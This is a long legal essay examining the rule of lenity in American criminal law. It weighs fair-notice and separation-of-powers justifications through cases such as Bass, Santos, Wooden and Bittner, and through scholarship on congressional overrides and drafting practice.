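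The rule of lenity is better for people without a lawyer, who will sometimes guess wrong about an unclear statute. Suppose a walker can't tell whether a statute bans picking mushrooms. If courts resolve doubts in favour of defendants, a walker who guesses wrong only misses the chance to pick some mushrooms legally. If courts resolve doubts against defendants, a walker who wrongly guesses that picking is legal can face six months in jail.

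### Gorsuch and Kavanaugh in *Wooden*

Gorsuch addressed the charge of fiction in *Wooden*. He agreed with the result but not with the majority's method, under which judges weigh the timing of the crimes, their location and how closely they were connected. He thought this would give similar defendants very different sentences. Since reasonable people could disagree about how many occasions there had been, he would have decided the case by lenity. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined his defence of the rule.

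Gorsuch admitted that most people do not read statutes in their spare time, and he doubted that they did in Marshall's time. But he wrote that the concern with notice "isn't about indulging a fantasy" and that it protects a promise that, whether or not people read the law, "they can suffer penalties only for violating standing rules announced in advance".

This defence is mainly about officials. A published rule stops prosecutors and judges from deciding after the event that a defendant's conduct deserves prison, even if the defendant has never heard of the rule. Gorsuch quotes Alexander Hamilton, who called punishing people for acts that broke no law at the time a favourite instrument of tyranny. The surveys don't weaken this argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading statutes.

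However, the government could reply that the statute in Wooden's case was a standing rule announced in advance, and that only its meaning was in dispute. Publication alone is no reason to choose the narrower meaning. Gorsuch must also claim that when reasonable people can read a statute either way, no settled rule covers the defendant until a court chooses a reading. That is plausible when the readings are equally good, but less convincing when the broad reading is clearly better but not certain. Gorsuch would apply lenity there too, as long as a reasonable doubt remains.

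Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately. He shared the concern about fair notice but disagreed about the remedy. He thought that judges who use all the ordinary tools of interpretation almost always find a best reading, so lenity would rarely matter. He quoted Kahan's remark that if lenity always comes last, "it should essentially come in never".

Kavanaugh preferred to rely on the presumption of mens rea, which generally requires the government to prove a guilty state of mind for each element of a crime. If the crime requires "willfulness", the Court usually also requires proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Kavanaugh suggested extending that requirement, or allowing a defence of mistake about the law, for people who did not know of a prohibition and could not reasonably have anticipated it.

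This would protect people from actual surprise better than lenity does. It could help a Wisconsin bystander who had never heard of the duty to assist, even though the statute was clear. But most of that protection would come from the extensions Kavanaugh proposes. The ordinary presumption usually concerns facts, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the walker knew there were mushrooms in the basket, but not that the walker knew the statute covered them.

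The mens rea presumption would not have helped Wooden either. He knew what he had done at the storage facility, and the only question was how the sentencing statute counted it. Gorsuch replied in a footnote that the presumption is one application of lenity rather than a substitute for it. The Court has often connected the two, but the presumption protects people who lacked a guilty mind, and Wooden needed protection from an unclear penalty.

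### 272 accounts in five reports

The Supreme Court case *Bittner v. United States* (2023) also concerned an unclear penalty. Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign bank accounts must report them to the government every year, and each unintentional violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. Alexandru Bittner emigrated from Romania to the United States and became a citizen. In 1990 he returned to Romania, where he built a successful business. He learned of the reporting duty only after moving back to the United States in 2011.

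Bittner then filed late reports for 2007 to 2011. The first versions left out most of his accounts, but the corrected ones listed 61, 51, 53, 53 and 54 accounts, a total of 272. At $10,000 per violation, the maximum penalty was $50,000 if each of the five defective reports counted as a violation, or $2.72 million if each account that Bittner had failed to report properly did. The government demanded the larger sum.

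The Court ruled five to four for Bittner. Gorsuch's opinion rested mainly on the text, in which Congress had expressly linked some penalties for wilful violations to individual accounts, but not penalties for innocent mistakes. Only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the part of his opinion on lenity and fair notice; the other three justices in the majority, including Kavanaugh, did not. Sotomayor, who had supported Gorsuch on lenity a year earlier, joined Barrett's dissent, which found the per-account reading more natural. Although the lenity discussion shows how a notice argument works, it is therefore not evidence that the Court accepts the argument.

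Gorsuch had good evidence that the penalty was unclear. The statute did not mention a separate penalty for each account in cases of innocent error, and the government had told the public in its own forms and letters that the penalty for failing to file could not exceed $10,000. The method of counting violations also affected criminal penalties, because wilful violations of the same law are crimes. A wilful offender with Bittner's accounts would have faced a maximum of 25 years in prison if violations were counted by report, and 1,360 years if they were counted by account.

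Gorsuch also cited a brief stating that many experienced tax professionals did not know about the reporting duty until about 2008. He reasoned that if they could not anticipate the government's theory of the penalty, ordinary people had no fair notice of it. But if professionals' ignorance were enough to defeat notice, Bittner should not have owed even the $50,000 that he accepted he might owe for five late reports.

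The distinction makes sense if notice means an opportunity to know. Someone who looked up the law in 2007 could have found the duty to report and the $10,000 penalty, but no clear statement that the penalty applied separately to each account. Bittner did not look because he did not know there was anything to look for, so he cannot say that the statute misled him. He can still object that the government was demanding a penalty it had never clearly announced.

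### Nam's proposal to make lenity an excuse

One can accept all of Holmes's premises and still reject his conclusion. If punishing someone without warning is unfair, the obvious remedy is to acquit that person. Lenity goes further and gives the statute a narrow meaning for everyone. Nam argues in *Lenity and the Meaning of Statutes* that this makes the rule both too broad and too narrow for its purpose.

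The rule is too broad partly because the same words often have both civil and criminal consequences. Nam's main example is a 1992 Supreme Court case about a federal tax on making short-barrelled rifles. A company sold a pistol with a shoulder stock and a barrel extension. Customers could assemble the parts into a long rifle, which the tax did not cover, or leave out the extension and make a short one. The company had paid the tax and was suing for a refund, so it faced no punishment, but the Court applied lenity because the same provision could also determine criminal liability. Nam worries that this approach makes it harder for the tax authorities to challenge abusive tax shelters, which exploit unclear tax law.

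To show that lenity can also be too narrow, Nam imagines a statute that forbids starting a fire next to a "bank". One person starts a fire next to a financial bank and another next to a river. Neither had clear warning, but no single meaning of "bank" acquits both. Gryphon identified the same difficulty with readings that each criminalise something the other permits.

Nam also points out that narrowing a vague law can leave it vague. If a court reads "do not drive dangerously" to mean "do not drive *clearly* dangerously", drivers will still disagree about what is clearly dangerous.

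Nam would therefore make lenity an excuse in criminal law, like duress or insanity. A court would use ordinary methods to find the statute's best reading but acquit a defendant who lacked fair notice that the law would punish the act. Both fire-starters could then go free, and the gun company would owe its tax if the statute's best reading required it. The excuse may not fully solve the problem of vagueness, since fair notice will presumably have borderline cases too.

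*Bouie* already works somewhat like this. It left South Carolina's broad reading of its trespass statute in place and protected only people who could not have foreseen that reading.

Nam's proposal need not depend on what each defendant actually knew. In Nam's view, a fair legal system must give ordinary people a way to act without risking punishment. A walker who had never read the forest statute could presumably still complain that it did not make clear how to avoid punishment. The excuse could therefore protect the same opportunity that lenity protects, without changing what the statute means in every other case.

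### The version of fair notice that survives

Even if few people read statutes, fair notice survives as a principle that people must have the opportunity to know the law. The state may punish an act only under a rule that existed beforehand, and only if someone who took reasonable trouble could have learned that the rule covered the act and how severe the penalty could be. Reasonable trouble may include asking an expert when the subject is technical. Even a thief can invoke the principle, but it most helps people accused of offences they could not have recognised by conscience alone.

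The principle is weaker than the one Holmes stated. A published court decision can count as warning, even if most people would never find it. The principle also doesn't require any particular body to make the rule. If a court had already held that mushrooms are plants, a walker who later picked them could have notice even though the legislature had never considered mushrooms.

That limits how far fair notice can justify lenity. Suppose the first walker ever prosecuted for picking mushrooms comes before a judge who thinks the broad reading is somewhat better. On Nam's approach, the judge could rule that mushrooms are plants and still acquit the walker, who had no clear warning. The ruling would give notice to a second walker who picked mushrooms the following week, and the state could fairly convict. Under the rule of lenity, the judge would instead hold that mushrooms are *not* plants, and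 both walkers would go free. Fair notice explains why the first walker should go free, but acquitting the second requires another reason, such as an objection to letting a judge decide that picking mushrooms is a crime.

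## The separation-of-powers argument in United States v. Bass

The best argument for basing the rule of lenity on legislative supremacy comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bass* (1971), where Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that legislatures, not courts, should define crimes.

Bass had a felony conviction in New York. Federal prosecutors showed that he had since possessed a pistol and, on another occasion, a shotgun. They charged him under a 1968 statute that punished any felon who "receives, possesses, or transports in commerce or affecting commerce" a firearm. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. "Commerce" here means trade across state lines. The Constitution gives Congress no general power over crime, so federal criminal statutes often require a link to such trade.

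### Three verbs and a missing comma

The dispute was over which verbs the statute's words about commerce modified. If they modified only "transports", the statute forbade felons to possess any gun, and Bass was guilty. If they modified all three verbs, prosecutors also had to connect his possession with interstate commerce, which they had not tried to do.

Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought the sentence was clear enough. Someone who would like "a cat, a dog, or a cow that jumps over the moon" does not expect the cat to jump. He also pointed out that the drafters had put commas around another phrase in the same sentence to make it apply to every verb, but had put none around the commerce phrase. Marshall replied that grammarians are "cheerfully tolerant" about commas at the end of a list, but he did not address the comparison with the other phrase. The cow example is weaker than it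 looks because readers already connect the jumping with the cow from the nursery rhyme, while the words about commerce make sense with all three verbs.

Marshall's better argument was that, on the government's reading, Congress had little reason to require a link with commerce for transport alone. Almost anyone who transports a gun also possesses it, so a ban on all possession would already cover nearly all transport. The government could not explain why Congress would have imposed the requirement only there.

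The legislative history, by contrast, suggested a complete ban on possession by felons. Senator Long had proposed the provision on the Senate floor, and the Senate passed it without hearings or a committee report. Long told his colleagues that felons would not be permitted to possess firearms, and he spoke of preventing assassinations, a goal that a complete ban would serve best. But one of the few members of the House to discuss the provision described it as covering guns taken, possessed or received "across State lines".

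Marshall conceded that the legislative history, taken alone, might favour the government, but he found the evidence as a whole inconclusive and adopted the narrower reading. However, he had also called it "far more likely" that Congress meant the commerce phrase to cover all three verbs. A judge who believed that could have ruled for Bass without any special rule for criminal statutes. *Bass* therefore matters more for Marshall's reasons for lenity than as an example of lenity changing a result.

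### Fair warning and the community's condemnation

Marshall based lenity on two policies. One was fair warning, for which he quoted Holmes's passage in *McBoyle*. Holmes had conceded that murderers and thieves are unlikely to study the law. In a footnote, Marshall replied that gun owners might be different, since it is reasonable to imagine a citizen taking care to possess a gun legally.

In the same footnote, Marshall admitted that it may be "unreal" to complain about notice in a state, such as New York, that had its own ban on felons possessing guns. Many other states had no such ban, so former offenders there had only the federal statute to guide them. Because Bass's case arose in New York, the fair-warning argument gave him little support, except perhaps as an objection to a federal penalty he had not been warned about.

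The other policy was legislative supremacy. Marshall reasoned that legislatures should decide what is criminal because criminal penalties are serious and punishment "usually represents the moral condemnation of the community". He quoted Judge Henry Friendly on the "instinctive distaste" for leaving people in prison unless the lawmaker has clearly said they should be there.

The severity of prison calls for caution from anyone who has the power to impose it. The point about condemnation is a reason to give that power to Congress rather than federal judges, who are not elected and so have a weaker claim to declare what the community condemns. Neither reason depends on what Bass knew about the law, and both apply equally to a walker who picks mushrooms after a judge has announced that they are plants.

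### The clear-statement rule for federalism

Marshall also decided the case on another ground, which is easy to confuse with lenity because it too requires Congress to speak clearly. Courts will not assume that Congress meant to significantly change the balance between federal and state authority unless it makes that clear. States can readily punish felons who possess guns. A federal ban on all such possession would have made a large amount of local crime a matter for federal police, and Marshall saw little sign that Congress had considered this.

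Unlike lenity, which protects defendants, this rule protects state governments. It would not help the walker in the state forest, because a state court applying a state statute takes no power from the state. But it could apply to a federal civil law that took over the management of state forests, even if nobody risked prison.

The Congressional Research Service lists lenity and the federalism presumption as separate tools. Its example for federalism is *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court required a clear indication that Congress meant a chemical-weapons statute to cover "purely local crimes". In *Major-Questions Lenity*, Johnson (2025) also separates the two, but regards the federalism presumption as one of several partial substitutes that the Court now uses for lenity.

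In *Bass*, Marshall relied on both grounds and did not say whether lenity alone would have been enough. That is another reason not to treat the result as proof of the rule's strength.

### *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin*

The idea that only Congress can create federal crimes is much older than *Bass*. In May 1806 Barzillai Hudson and George Goodwin, the editors of the *Connecticut Courant*, reprinted an article accusing President Thomas Jefferson's administration and Congress of secretly voting two million dollars to Napoleon for permission to make a treaty with Spain. A federal grand jury indicted both editors for seditious libel, the crime of publishing attacks on the government.

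No federal statute covered the charge. The Sedition Act of 1798 had expired in 1801, according to the Federal Judicial Center's short history of the case, *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (2020). The prosecution relied instead on the common law, the rules that judges had developed through their decisions. The two trial judges disagreed about whether they could hear such a case and sent the question to the Supreme Court.

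In *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), Justice William Johnson wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that federal courts could not punish an act as a crime unless Congress had made it one. Before a federal court can try anyone, he wrote, Congress "must first make an act a crime, affix a punishment to it" and say which court has jurisdiction. His opinion is short and cites no precedent, and the lawyers on both sides had declined to argue the case.

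The reasoning is narrower than that sentence suggests. Congress creates the lower federal courts, so they have only the jurisdiction Congress gives them, and Congress had not given them jurisdiction over common-law crimes. The justices expressly left open whether Congress *could* give them that jurisdiction. They also accepted that courts may punish contempt without a statute, because courts could not function without the power to enforce order.

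*Hudson and Goodwin* therefore shows only that federal courts had no authority to invent crimes, not that judge-made crimes are always illegitimate, and it did not bind state courts applying state law. Marshall's reasons in *Bass* also apply to state courts, because prison is just as severe, and a conviction carries just as much condemnation, when a state judge decides what is criminal.

*Hudson and Goodwin* prevents a federal judge from declaring an act criminal when no statute mentions it. Lenity is relevant because a judge can also create a crime under the guise of interpreting a statute. Johnson argues that strict construction was meant to stop prosecutors and courts from doing this. Shadgett similarly describes *Wiltberger*, decided eight years after *Hudson and Goodwin*, as its companion case.

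### The premises of the argument

Put together, the argument from legislative supremacy runs roughly like this:

1. Only the legislature may make an act a crime and set its punishment.
2. A court that punishes an act the legislature has not made criminal therefore uses a power it does not have.
3. If a statute is unclear, a court that reads it broadly may punish an act the legislature did not make criminal, and a court that reads it narrowly may excuse an act the legislature did make criminal.
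4. It is worse for a court to punish without the legislature's authority than to leave unpunished something the legislature made criminal.
5. Courts should therefore read unclear criminal statutes narrowly.

The separation-of-powers argument doesn't depend on whether anyone reads statutes. An earlier court decision may give people fair notice, but it doesn't solve the separation-of-powers problem. If the legislature never made mushroom picking a crime, a judge's ruling that it is one doesn't create the authority to punish it, even if newspapers report the ruling widely.

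The first premise may mean only that Congress is entitled to decide what is criminal, in which case it could presumably pass a vague statute and let the courts work out the details. Johnson adopts a stricter view, taken from Dan Kahan's account of the early cases, that Congress is also *obliged* to define crimes, even when doing so is inconvenient, and that courts should not accept the job if Congress tries to hand it over.

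Johnson supports the stricter view with a comparison from administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts presume that Congress has not authorised a regulator to decide matters of "vast economic and political significance" unless a statute clearly says so. Johnson thinks courts should be similarly reluctant to find that Congress has left them to define important crimes. The comparison shows that requiring clear authority need not be special treatment for defendants. But it works better for a fraud statute that might cover millions of ordinary transactions than for a minor rule about mushrooms, which has little economic or political significance.

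### Faithful agency and forbearance

The argument favours defendants because of its fourth premise. Shadgett divides legislative supremacy into faithful agency and forbearance, and the premise depends on forbearance. Faithful agency cannot support it, because a faithful agent regards a mistake in either direction as equally bad.

Suppose a judge thinks the broad reading of a statute is correct with probability *p*, and regards a wrongly broad reading as *k* times as bad as a wrongly narrow one. The expected harm of reading the statute broadly is then *k*(1 − *p*), and the expected harm of reading it narrowly is *p*. The judge should choose the broad reading only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1).

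For a faithful agent, *k* is 1, so the threshold is one half. If the judge thinks it twice as likely as not that "plant" includes mushrooms, *p* is two thirds and the walker is guilty. If the judge considers a wrongly broad reading three times as bad as a wrongly narrow one, the threshold rises to three quarters and the walker is acquitted. No court calculates like this, but the formula shows what happens in a tie. When *p* is exactly one half, faithful agency gives no reason to choose either reading, and any forbearance favours the narrow one. Even a rule of lenity that only breaks ties therefore needs some forbearance to explain why the defendant wins them.

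Marshall's two reasons in *Bass* for having legislatures define crimes can help explain why *k* should be greater than 1. If prison is severe and conviction expresses the community's condemnation, imposing them without authority is a serious wrong. Shadgett also compares lenity with the rule that prosecutors must prove the facts beyond a reasonable doubt. Criminal courts already accept that some guilty people will go free because they consider convicting the innocent a worse mistake. On this view, lenity extends the same preference from doubts about facts to doubts about law.

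Shadgett blames Justice Felix Frankfurter for separating the two values in the 1950s and early 1960s. Frankfurter led the Court towards the modern two-step method. Like Kavanaugh in *Wooden*, he believed that a careful reader would almost always find one meaning at least slightly more probable. If he was right, exact ties almost never happen, so forbearance almost never affects the outcome of a case.

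*Bass* gives some support to both approaches. Marshall examined the grammar, a related gun statute and the floor debates before he mentioned lenity, the order Frankfurter recommended. But he then said Congress had not "plainly and unmistakably" made mere possession a federal crime. A reading only slightly more probable than its rival would not meet that standard.

Marshall showed much less restraint in the last part of the opinion. He had decided that every offence needed a link with commerce, so he had to say what kind of link was enough. He held that for *receiving* a gun, prosecutors need only show that it had previously travelled in interstate commerce. He acknowledged that this was not the narrowest possible reading, and defended it by citing Congress's purpose of keeping guns away from felons. Justice William Brennan joined the rest of the opinion but not this part.

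In *Scarborough v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted the same proof for *possession*. A felon who kept a gun at home could be guilty because someone else had once brought it across a state line. The requirement that won Bass his case therefore helped later defendants much less.

### Scalia and the weight of inertia in *Santos*

Justice Antonin Scalia gave a different reason for favouring the narrower reading in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Santos* (2008). From the 1970s until 1994, Efrain Santos ran an illegal lottery in Indiana. His runners gathered bets in bars and restaurants, kept 15% to 25% as commission, and passed the rest to collectors. Santos used some of the money to pay the collectors and the winners.

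A jury convicted Santos of gambling offences and money laundering, and he received 60 months in prison for the gambling and 210 for the laundering. The money-laundering statute prohibited using the "proceeds" of certain crimes to promote more crime, but did not define the word. If "proceeds" meant all the money a crime brought in, Santos had laundered money by paying his lottery's winners. If it meant profits, he had not, because money spent on running the lottery was not profit.

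Scalia, writing for four justices, found that dictionaries supported both meanings and that every provision of the statute made sense with either. He called this a tie, which the defendant must win, and refused to "play the part of a mind reader" about what Congress had wanted. He also found it strange that, under the broad reading, nearly every lottery operator facing up to five years for illegal gambling would also face up to twenty for money laundering, since nearly every illegal lottery pays its winners.

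Scalia wrote that lenity keeps courts from making criminal law in Congress's place and puts "the weight of inertia" on the party best able to get Congress to speak more clearly. He did not develop the second point, but the reasoning is fairly simple. Congress is slow to change statutes, so a court's reading will probably last unless somebody persuades Congress to act. The Justice Department can ask for an amendment if a court reads a criminal statute too narrowly, but the people who most need an amendment after an overly broad reading are defendants and prisoners, who are less able to persuade Congress.

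Shadgett cites research by the law professors Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge, who found that the department has been remarkably successful at persuading Congress to reverse narrow readings. Defendants lack similar influence, and almost no American prisoners can vote.

This supports the fourth premise without relying on the special severity of punishment. Even if the two mistakes were equally bad on the day of the decision, a wrongly broad reading would tend to last longer and so do more harm. A judge who cared only about carrying out Congress's wishes over time could therefore accept some forbearance.

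The aftermath of *Santos* fits Scalia's prediction. The government lost its argument over the word "proceeds" when the Court decided the case on June 2, 2008. Less than a year later, on May 20, 2009, the president signed a law that defined the word to include gross receipts (Verrilli, Caldwell and Pearce, 2016, *Brief for the United States in Opposition*). The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Lineberry* (2012) describes the amendment as a response to *Santos* that effectively overruled it for future cases. This single example shows that the government can overcome inertia quickly, but it cannot show how long a mistake in the other direction would have lasted.

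The amendment may also suggest that Scalia had chosen the wrong reading. *Rule of Lenity* (2008), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes Justice Samuel Alito's warning in dissent that the decision would "frustrate Congress' intent and maim a statute" aimed at organised crime. But the amendment is better evidence of what Congress wanted in 2009 than of what it had enacted in 1986. On the inertia argument, a court can risk reading a statute too narrowly because Congress can correct the mistake. This correction, however, came too late to affect people who had already committed the conduct.

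Scalia's reasoning did not win a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens supplied the fifth vote for Santos, but thought "proceeds" could mean profits for a gambling business and total receipts for drug sales. In his view, Congress effectively delegates the choice to judges when it leaves such a word undefined, which Johnson's version of the first premise forbids. The *Harvard Law Review* comment nevertheless expressed hope that *Santos* had begun to revive lenity. Johnson's later survey suggests it had not, since the Court has not needed the rule to justify a narrow reading for more than a decade.

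The inertia argument also depends on who the defendant is. An illegal lottery operator is unlikely to persuade Congress to change the money-laundering statute, but a large bank charged under the same statute may have lobbyists. If the bank can get Congress's attention as easily as the Justice Department can, inertia gives the court little reason to prefer the narrow reading. The case for that reading must then rest on the principle that it is wrong to punish someone without authority from Congress.

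## Whether respect for the legislature supports narrow readings

Legislative supremacy seems to count against the rule of lenity as much as for it. A court that wrongly acquits departs from the enacted law as far as one that wrongly convicts, so judges whose only duty is to obey the legislature should choose the most probable reading of a statute, whether broad or narrow.

This symmetry objection applies only when a judge must decide how far an existing statute extends, so it does not undermine *Hudson and Goodwin*.

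### How much worse a wrongful punishment has to be

To answer the objection, a defender of lenity must show that wrongful punishment is worse than wrongful acquittal, where "wrongful" means contrary to what the legislature enacted. Rearranging the formula for forbearance shows that if the broad reading is right with probability *p*, wrongful punishment must be more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as bad as wrongful acquittal.

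Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that "plant" in a criminal statute includes mushrooms. Convicting the defendant carries a 40% risk of wrongful punishment, and acquitting carries a 60% risk of wrongful acquittal. Acquittal is the better choice only if wrongful punishment is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongful acquittal. If the judge is 90% sure of the broad reading, wrongful punishment must be more than nine times as bad.

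| Chance that the broad reading is right | How many times worse wrongful punishment must be |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 60% | more than 1.5 |
| 75% | more than 3 |
| 90% | more than 9 |
| 95% | more than 19 |

Courts have not settled how far up this scale lenity should go. Some judges apply it whenever they have a reasonable doubt about what a statute means, while others require "grievous ambiguity". According to SCOTUSblog, every federal court of appeals has used both standards. If a 10% doubt is reasonable, the reasonable-doubt standard requires a ratio above nine.

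Nothing in the idea of legislative supremacy supplies this ratio, so the argument needs another premise.

### The gravity of punishment

The severity of prison is the most obvious reason to treat the two mistakes differently. Shadgett's comparison with proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard the Supreme Court held in 1970 to be part of due process, suggests how large the difference might be. Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that ratio would favour the narrow reading of a statute unless the broad one was at least about 91% likely to be correct.

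But Blackstone's innocent person had not done the act. The jury found that McBoyle had arranged the theft of an airplane, and the only question on appeal was whether a particular federal statute covered it. Punishing him without authority from Congress would have been wrong, but it is hard to believe it would have been as bad as imprisoning someone who had no part in the theft.

Rulings on law also affect more people than verdicts do. A jury that wrongly acquits a thief frees one person, but if the Supreme Court wrongly holds that a statute excludes airplanes, every later airplane thief escapes that statute until Congress amends it. Wrongly broad rulings also affect later cases, so this doesn't favour either side, but it means that a judge cannot treat a wrongly narrow ruling as leniency towards only one defendant. In *Bass*, such a ruling might have left guns with felons whom Congress wanted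 to disarm.

Severity supports a ratio above one, perhaps well above for long sentences and only slightly above for small fines. But severity would matter even if judges made all the criminal law, so a judge who relies on it adds a concern for liberty to the argument from legislative supremacy. On Barrett's account, that concern can only break ties unless it has a specific constitutional basis. The reasonable-doubt rule may be the best candidate for that basis, though the 1970 decision applied that rule to questions of fact.

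### Which mistakes Congress corrects

Under Scalia's inertia argument in *Santos*, the relative harm of wrongly narrow and wrongly broad rulings depends on how long each lasts. Suppose both do the same harm each year, but Congress corrects a wrongly narrow ruling after four years on average and a wrongly broad one after twelve. The wrongly broad ruling then does three times as much harm, so a judge should prefer the narrow reading unless the broad one is more than 75% likely to be correct. To justify a narrow reading when the broad one is 90% likely to be correct, wrongly broad rulings would have to last more than nine times as long as wrongly narrow ones.

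According to Murphy (2019), in *Lenity and the Constitution*, the law professor Einer Elhauge calls lenity a "preference-eliciting" rule that burdens prosecutors. Under such a rule, courts decide against the side that can get Congress to clarify the statute.

*Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge 2014) provides the best evidence about whom Congress responds to. Christiansen and Eskridge searched committee reports and a legal database for statutes that reversed or materially changed a Supreme Court reading of a statute, and found 286 overrides of 275 decisions. The Justice Department or another federal agency was noticeably involved in 70% of the overrides, and Congress adopted the agency's view in three-quarters of those. Congress was also more likely to override decisions that narrowed federal regulation, except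 in tax and intellectual property.

Very few overrides helped prisoners or the poor, while many served prosecutors, businesses and state governments. Prisoners almost never testified about overrides, even though overrides often affected them. Christiansen and Eskridge conclude that courts should resolve close cases in favour of groups that Congress tends not to hear from, and they defend lenity as one of several rules that invite Congress to respond.

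This supports a ratio above one but does not show how large it is. Congress may seldom help prisoners because they lack influence, or because it agrees with the harsh readings, in which case those readings may not have been mistakes. The study also found that overrides fell sharply after 1998. If Congress now corrects few rulings of either kind, both kinds of mistake last a long time and the ratio moves towards one.

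According to Solan, Congress rarely overrides decisions based on lenity, although it often overrides decisions that rely on a supposedly plain meaning. Perhaps judges have used lenity mostly where Congress did not much mind the result. Even so, the quick amendment after *Santos* may be unusual, and a judge should not assume that Congress will correct a narrow reading.

### Price on democratic accountability

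Price (2004), in *The Rule of Lenity as a Rule of Structure*, defends lenity on the ground that it makes criminal justice more democratically accountable. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Price writes that rules for reading statutes are "inevitably about more than the meaning of words in a text", since they also determine how much power legislatures can delegate.

A legislator who votes for an unclear ban on removing "plants" can tell conservationists that it protects mushrooms and tell foragers that it doesn't. If courts read the ban broadly, the legislator never has to choose. Prosecutors can then charge the occasional commercial picker and leave families with baskets alone, so few voters learn how much the law covers. Under a narrow reading, prosecutors can't extend the ban to mushrooms, so someone has to propose a bill that mentions them and legislators have to vote on it. Shadgett makes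 a similar point about "crowd-pleasing generalities", which let legislators take credit for being tough while less accountable officials decide whom to punish.

This argument explains why the burden should fall on the government. A broad reading could also prompt the legislature to clarify the law, since foragers could ask for an exemption. But prosecutors can prevent most complaints about a broad law by enforcing it selectively, and they can't similarly reduce the effects of a narrow one.

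A public vote might not protect anyone. Price himself refers to a "hydraulic pressure" that pushes criminal legislation towards unreasonable extremes. A legislature that must write clearly may enact a clear and very harsh law, much as Parliament replaced "other cattle" with a list of animals. This is no objection if the aim is accountability rather than leniency, because voters can see the list and blame the people who wrote it.

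The more serious difficulty is that Congress does not always change criminal law openly. Christiansen and Eskridge rated each override by how clearly committees explained it, how thoroughly they debated it and whether both sides testified. More than half did well on all three measures, and fewer than a tenth did badly. But overrides on crime control and prisoners were overrepresented among those that did badly, which included three from a single 1995 statute on prisoners' lawsuits. Even if a narrow ruling sends a question back to Congress, Congress may not debate it.

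### Whether Congress drafts with lenity in mind

Another answer to the symmetry objection is that Congress already knows the rule. If the people who write criminal statutes expect courts to resolve doubts for the defendant, they enact the narrower law when they use unclear words, and a court that reads those words narrowly is following Congress's instructions. Scalia defended old canons like lenity this way in a 2012 book with Bryan Garner, writing that rules so deeply ingrained "must be known to both drafter and reader alike".

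In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) tested the assumption by surveying 137 lawyers on the staff of congressional committees and drafting offices. Such staff write most of the text that members vote on. Of the 65 who had helped draft criminal legislation, only 23 (35%) recognised the rule of lenity by name. Fifteen of the 23 worked for the House or Senate Judiciary Committees, which handle most criminal bills.

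Gluck and Bressman's survey asked about lenity only by name. They cut a question about the idea behind it to keep the interviews under an hour, because they had not expected so many drafters to be unfamiliar with the term. This matters because the same drafters often followed canons they could not name. For example, few knew the Latin name for the canon about general words at the end of a list, but they followed it when they wrote lists. Drafters might likewise know that courts are careful with criminal statutes without knowing the word "lenity".

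However, lenity comes less naturally than the canon about lists, which people follow just by using English, because nobody follows lenity without knowing how courts treat doubtful criminal laws. Even people who recognise a canon may not know how courts apply it. About 80% of the staff recognised at least one of two canons that protect state authority from unclear federal statutes, but only 6% of the respondents expected courts to resolve doubts about displacing state law in the states' favour, as the relevant canon usually requires.

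The finding seriously weakens the claim that a narrow reading is probably what Congress had in mind. It also weakens the accountability argument, because drafters who do not expect a narrow reading have no reason to write more clearly in advance. It does not undermine MacPhee's version of lenity, which depends on what a reasonable reader would understand, whatever the drafters knew, or the view that the Constitution requires caution. Courts may be partly to blame for drafters not expecting narrow readings. In the survey, 81% of staff said that more consistent use of canons would affect how they drafted, and a drafter can hardly plan for lenity when the same court applies two different versions of it.

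### Kahan on delegation

Kahan goes further, arguing that even a Congress that knew about lenity might not want it. Criminal statutes are hard to write, and frauds in particular take forms that no legislator can list in advance. Congress may therefore prefer to pass a broad statute and let courts work out the details case by case. According to Kahan, lenity prevents this by "forcing Congress to shoulder the entire burden of criminal lawmaking". Courts that apply the rule in the name of legislative supremacy are then overriding the legislature's choice about how to legislate.

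Legislatures have shown some hostility to the rule. California and New York abolished it by statute more than a century ago, and many other states followed. California's penal code requires courts to read its provisions "according to the fair import of their terms". Congress considered similar bills in 1977 and 1979 but did not enact them.

Solan reports that courts still apply lenity in some cases in states whose legislatures have abolished it. This is awkward for anyone who bases lenity on deference to the legislature. A judge who applies the rule in those states cannot claim to be carrying out the legislature's wishes, and has to claim instead that the constitution limits what a legislature may ask of a court.

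The usual reply to Kahan is that the Constitution gives Congress the power to define crimes, and Congress may not delegate it. A summary published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, compares Congress to an agent in business. Someone who chooses an agent for a particular task normally expects that agent to do it personally, and Congress holds its power as the agent of the people. On this view, Congress's wish to delegate the power does not settle whether it may.

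Courts have never enforced this principle strictly, and Congress routinely lets agencies write binding rules. The limits on this delegation remain in dispute, even for criminal law. The Buckeye Institute's *Amicus Brief in Pheasant v United States* (2026) describes a petition to the Supreme Court over whether a statute gives the executive branch too much power to define crimes. If Congress may let an agency define crimes, it is harder to explain why Congress may not let courts do so.

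Kahan's factual claim is also open to question, because Congress may write unclear statutes without meaning to delegate anything. In the Gluck and Bressman survey, as Jotwell summarises it, 91% of the congressional staff said that statutes are sometimes unclear because Congress wants agencies to make the decision. But 92% also mentioned lack of time, and 99% mentioned the need for consensus. The answers concerned legislation generally, and the staff described delegation to agencies, not judges. This fits the original objection less well than it fits Kahan's later proposal that courts should defer to the Justice Department's reading of criminal statutes. That proposal has the disadvantage of letting the prosecutor decide what the crime is.

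The Supreme Court has since become less willing to infer delegation from silence. For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, partly on the theory that Congress had implicitly left the choice to the agency. The Court abandoned that approach in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). As Keane (2026) explains, ambiguity alone no longer counts as an implicit delegation, although courts must still respect a statute that directs an agency to define a term. If unclear words do not give power to an expert agency, it is difficult to see why they should give judges the power to create crimes. But *Loper Bright* gives lenity little support, because it requires courts to find the best reading of the statute, which is the approach the symmetry objection supports.

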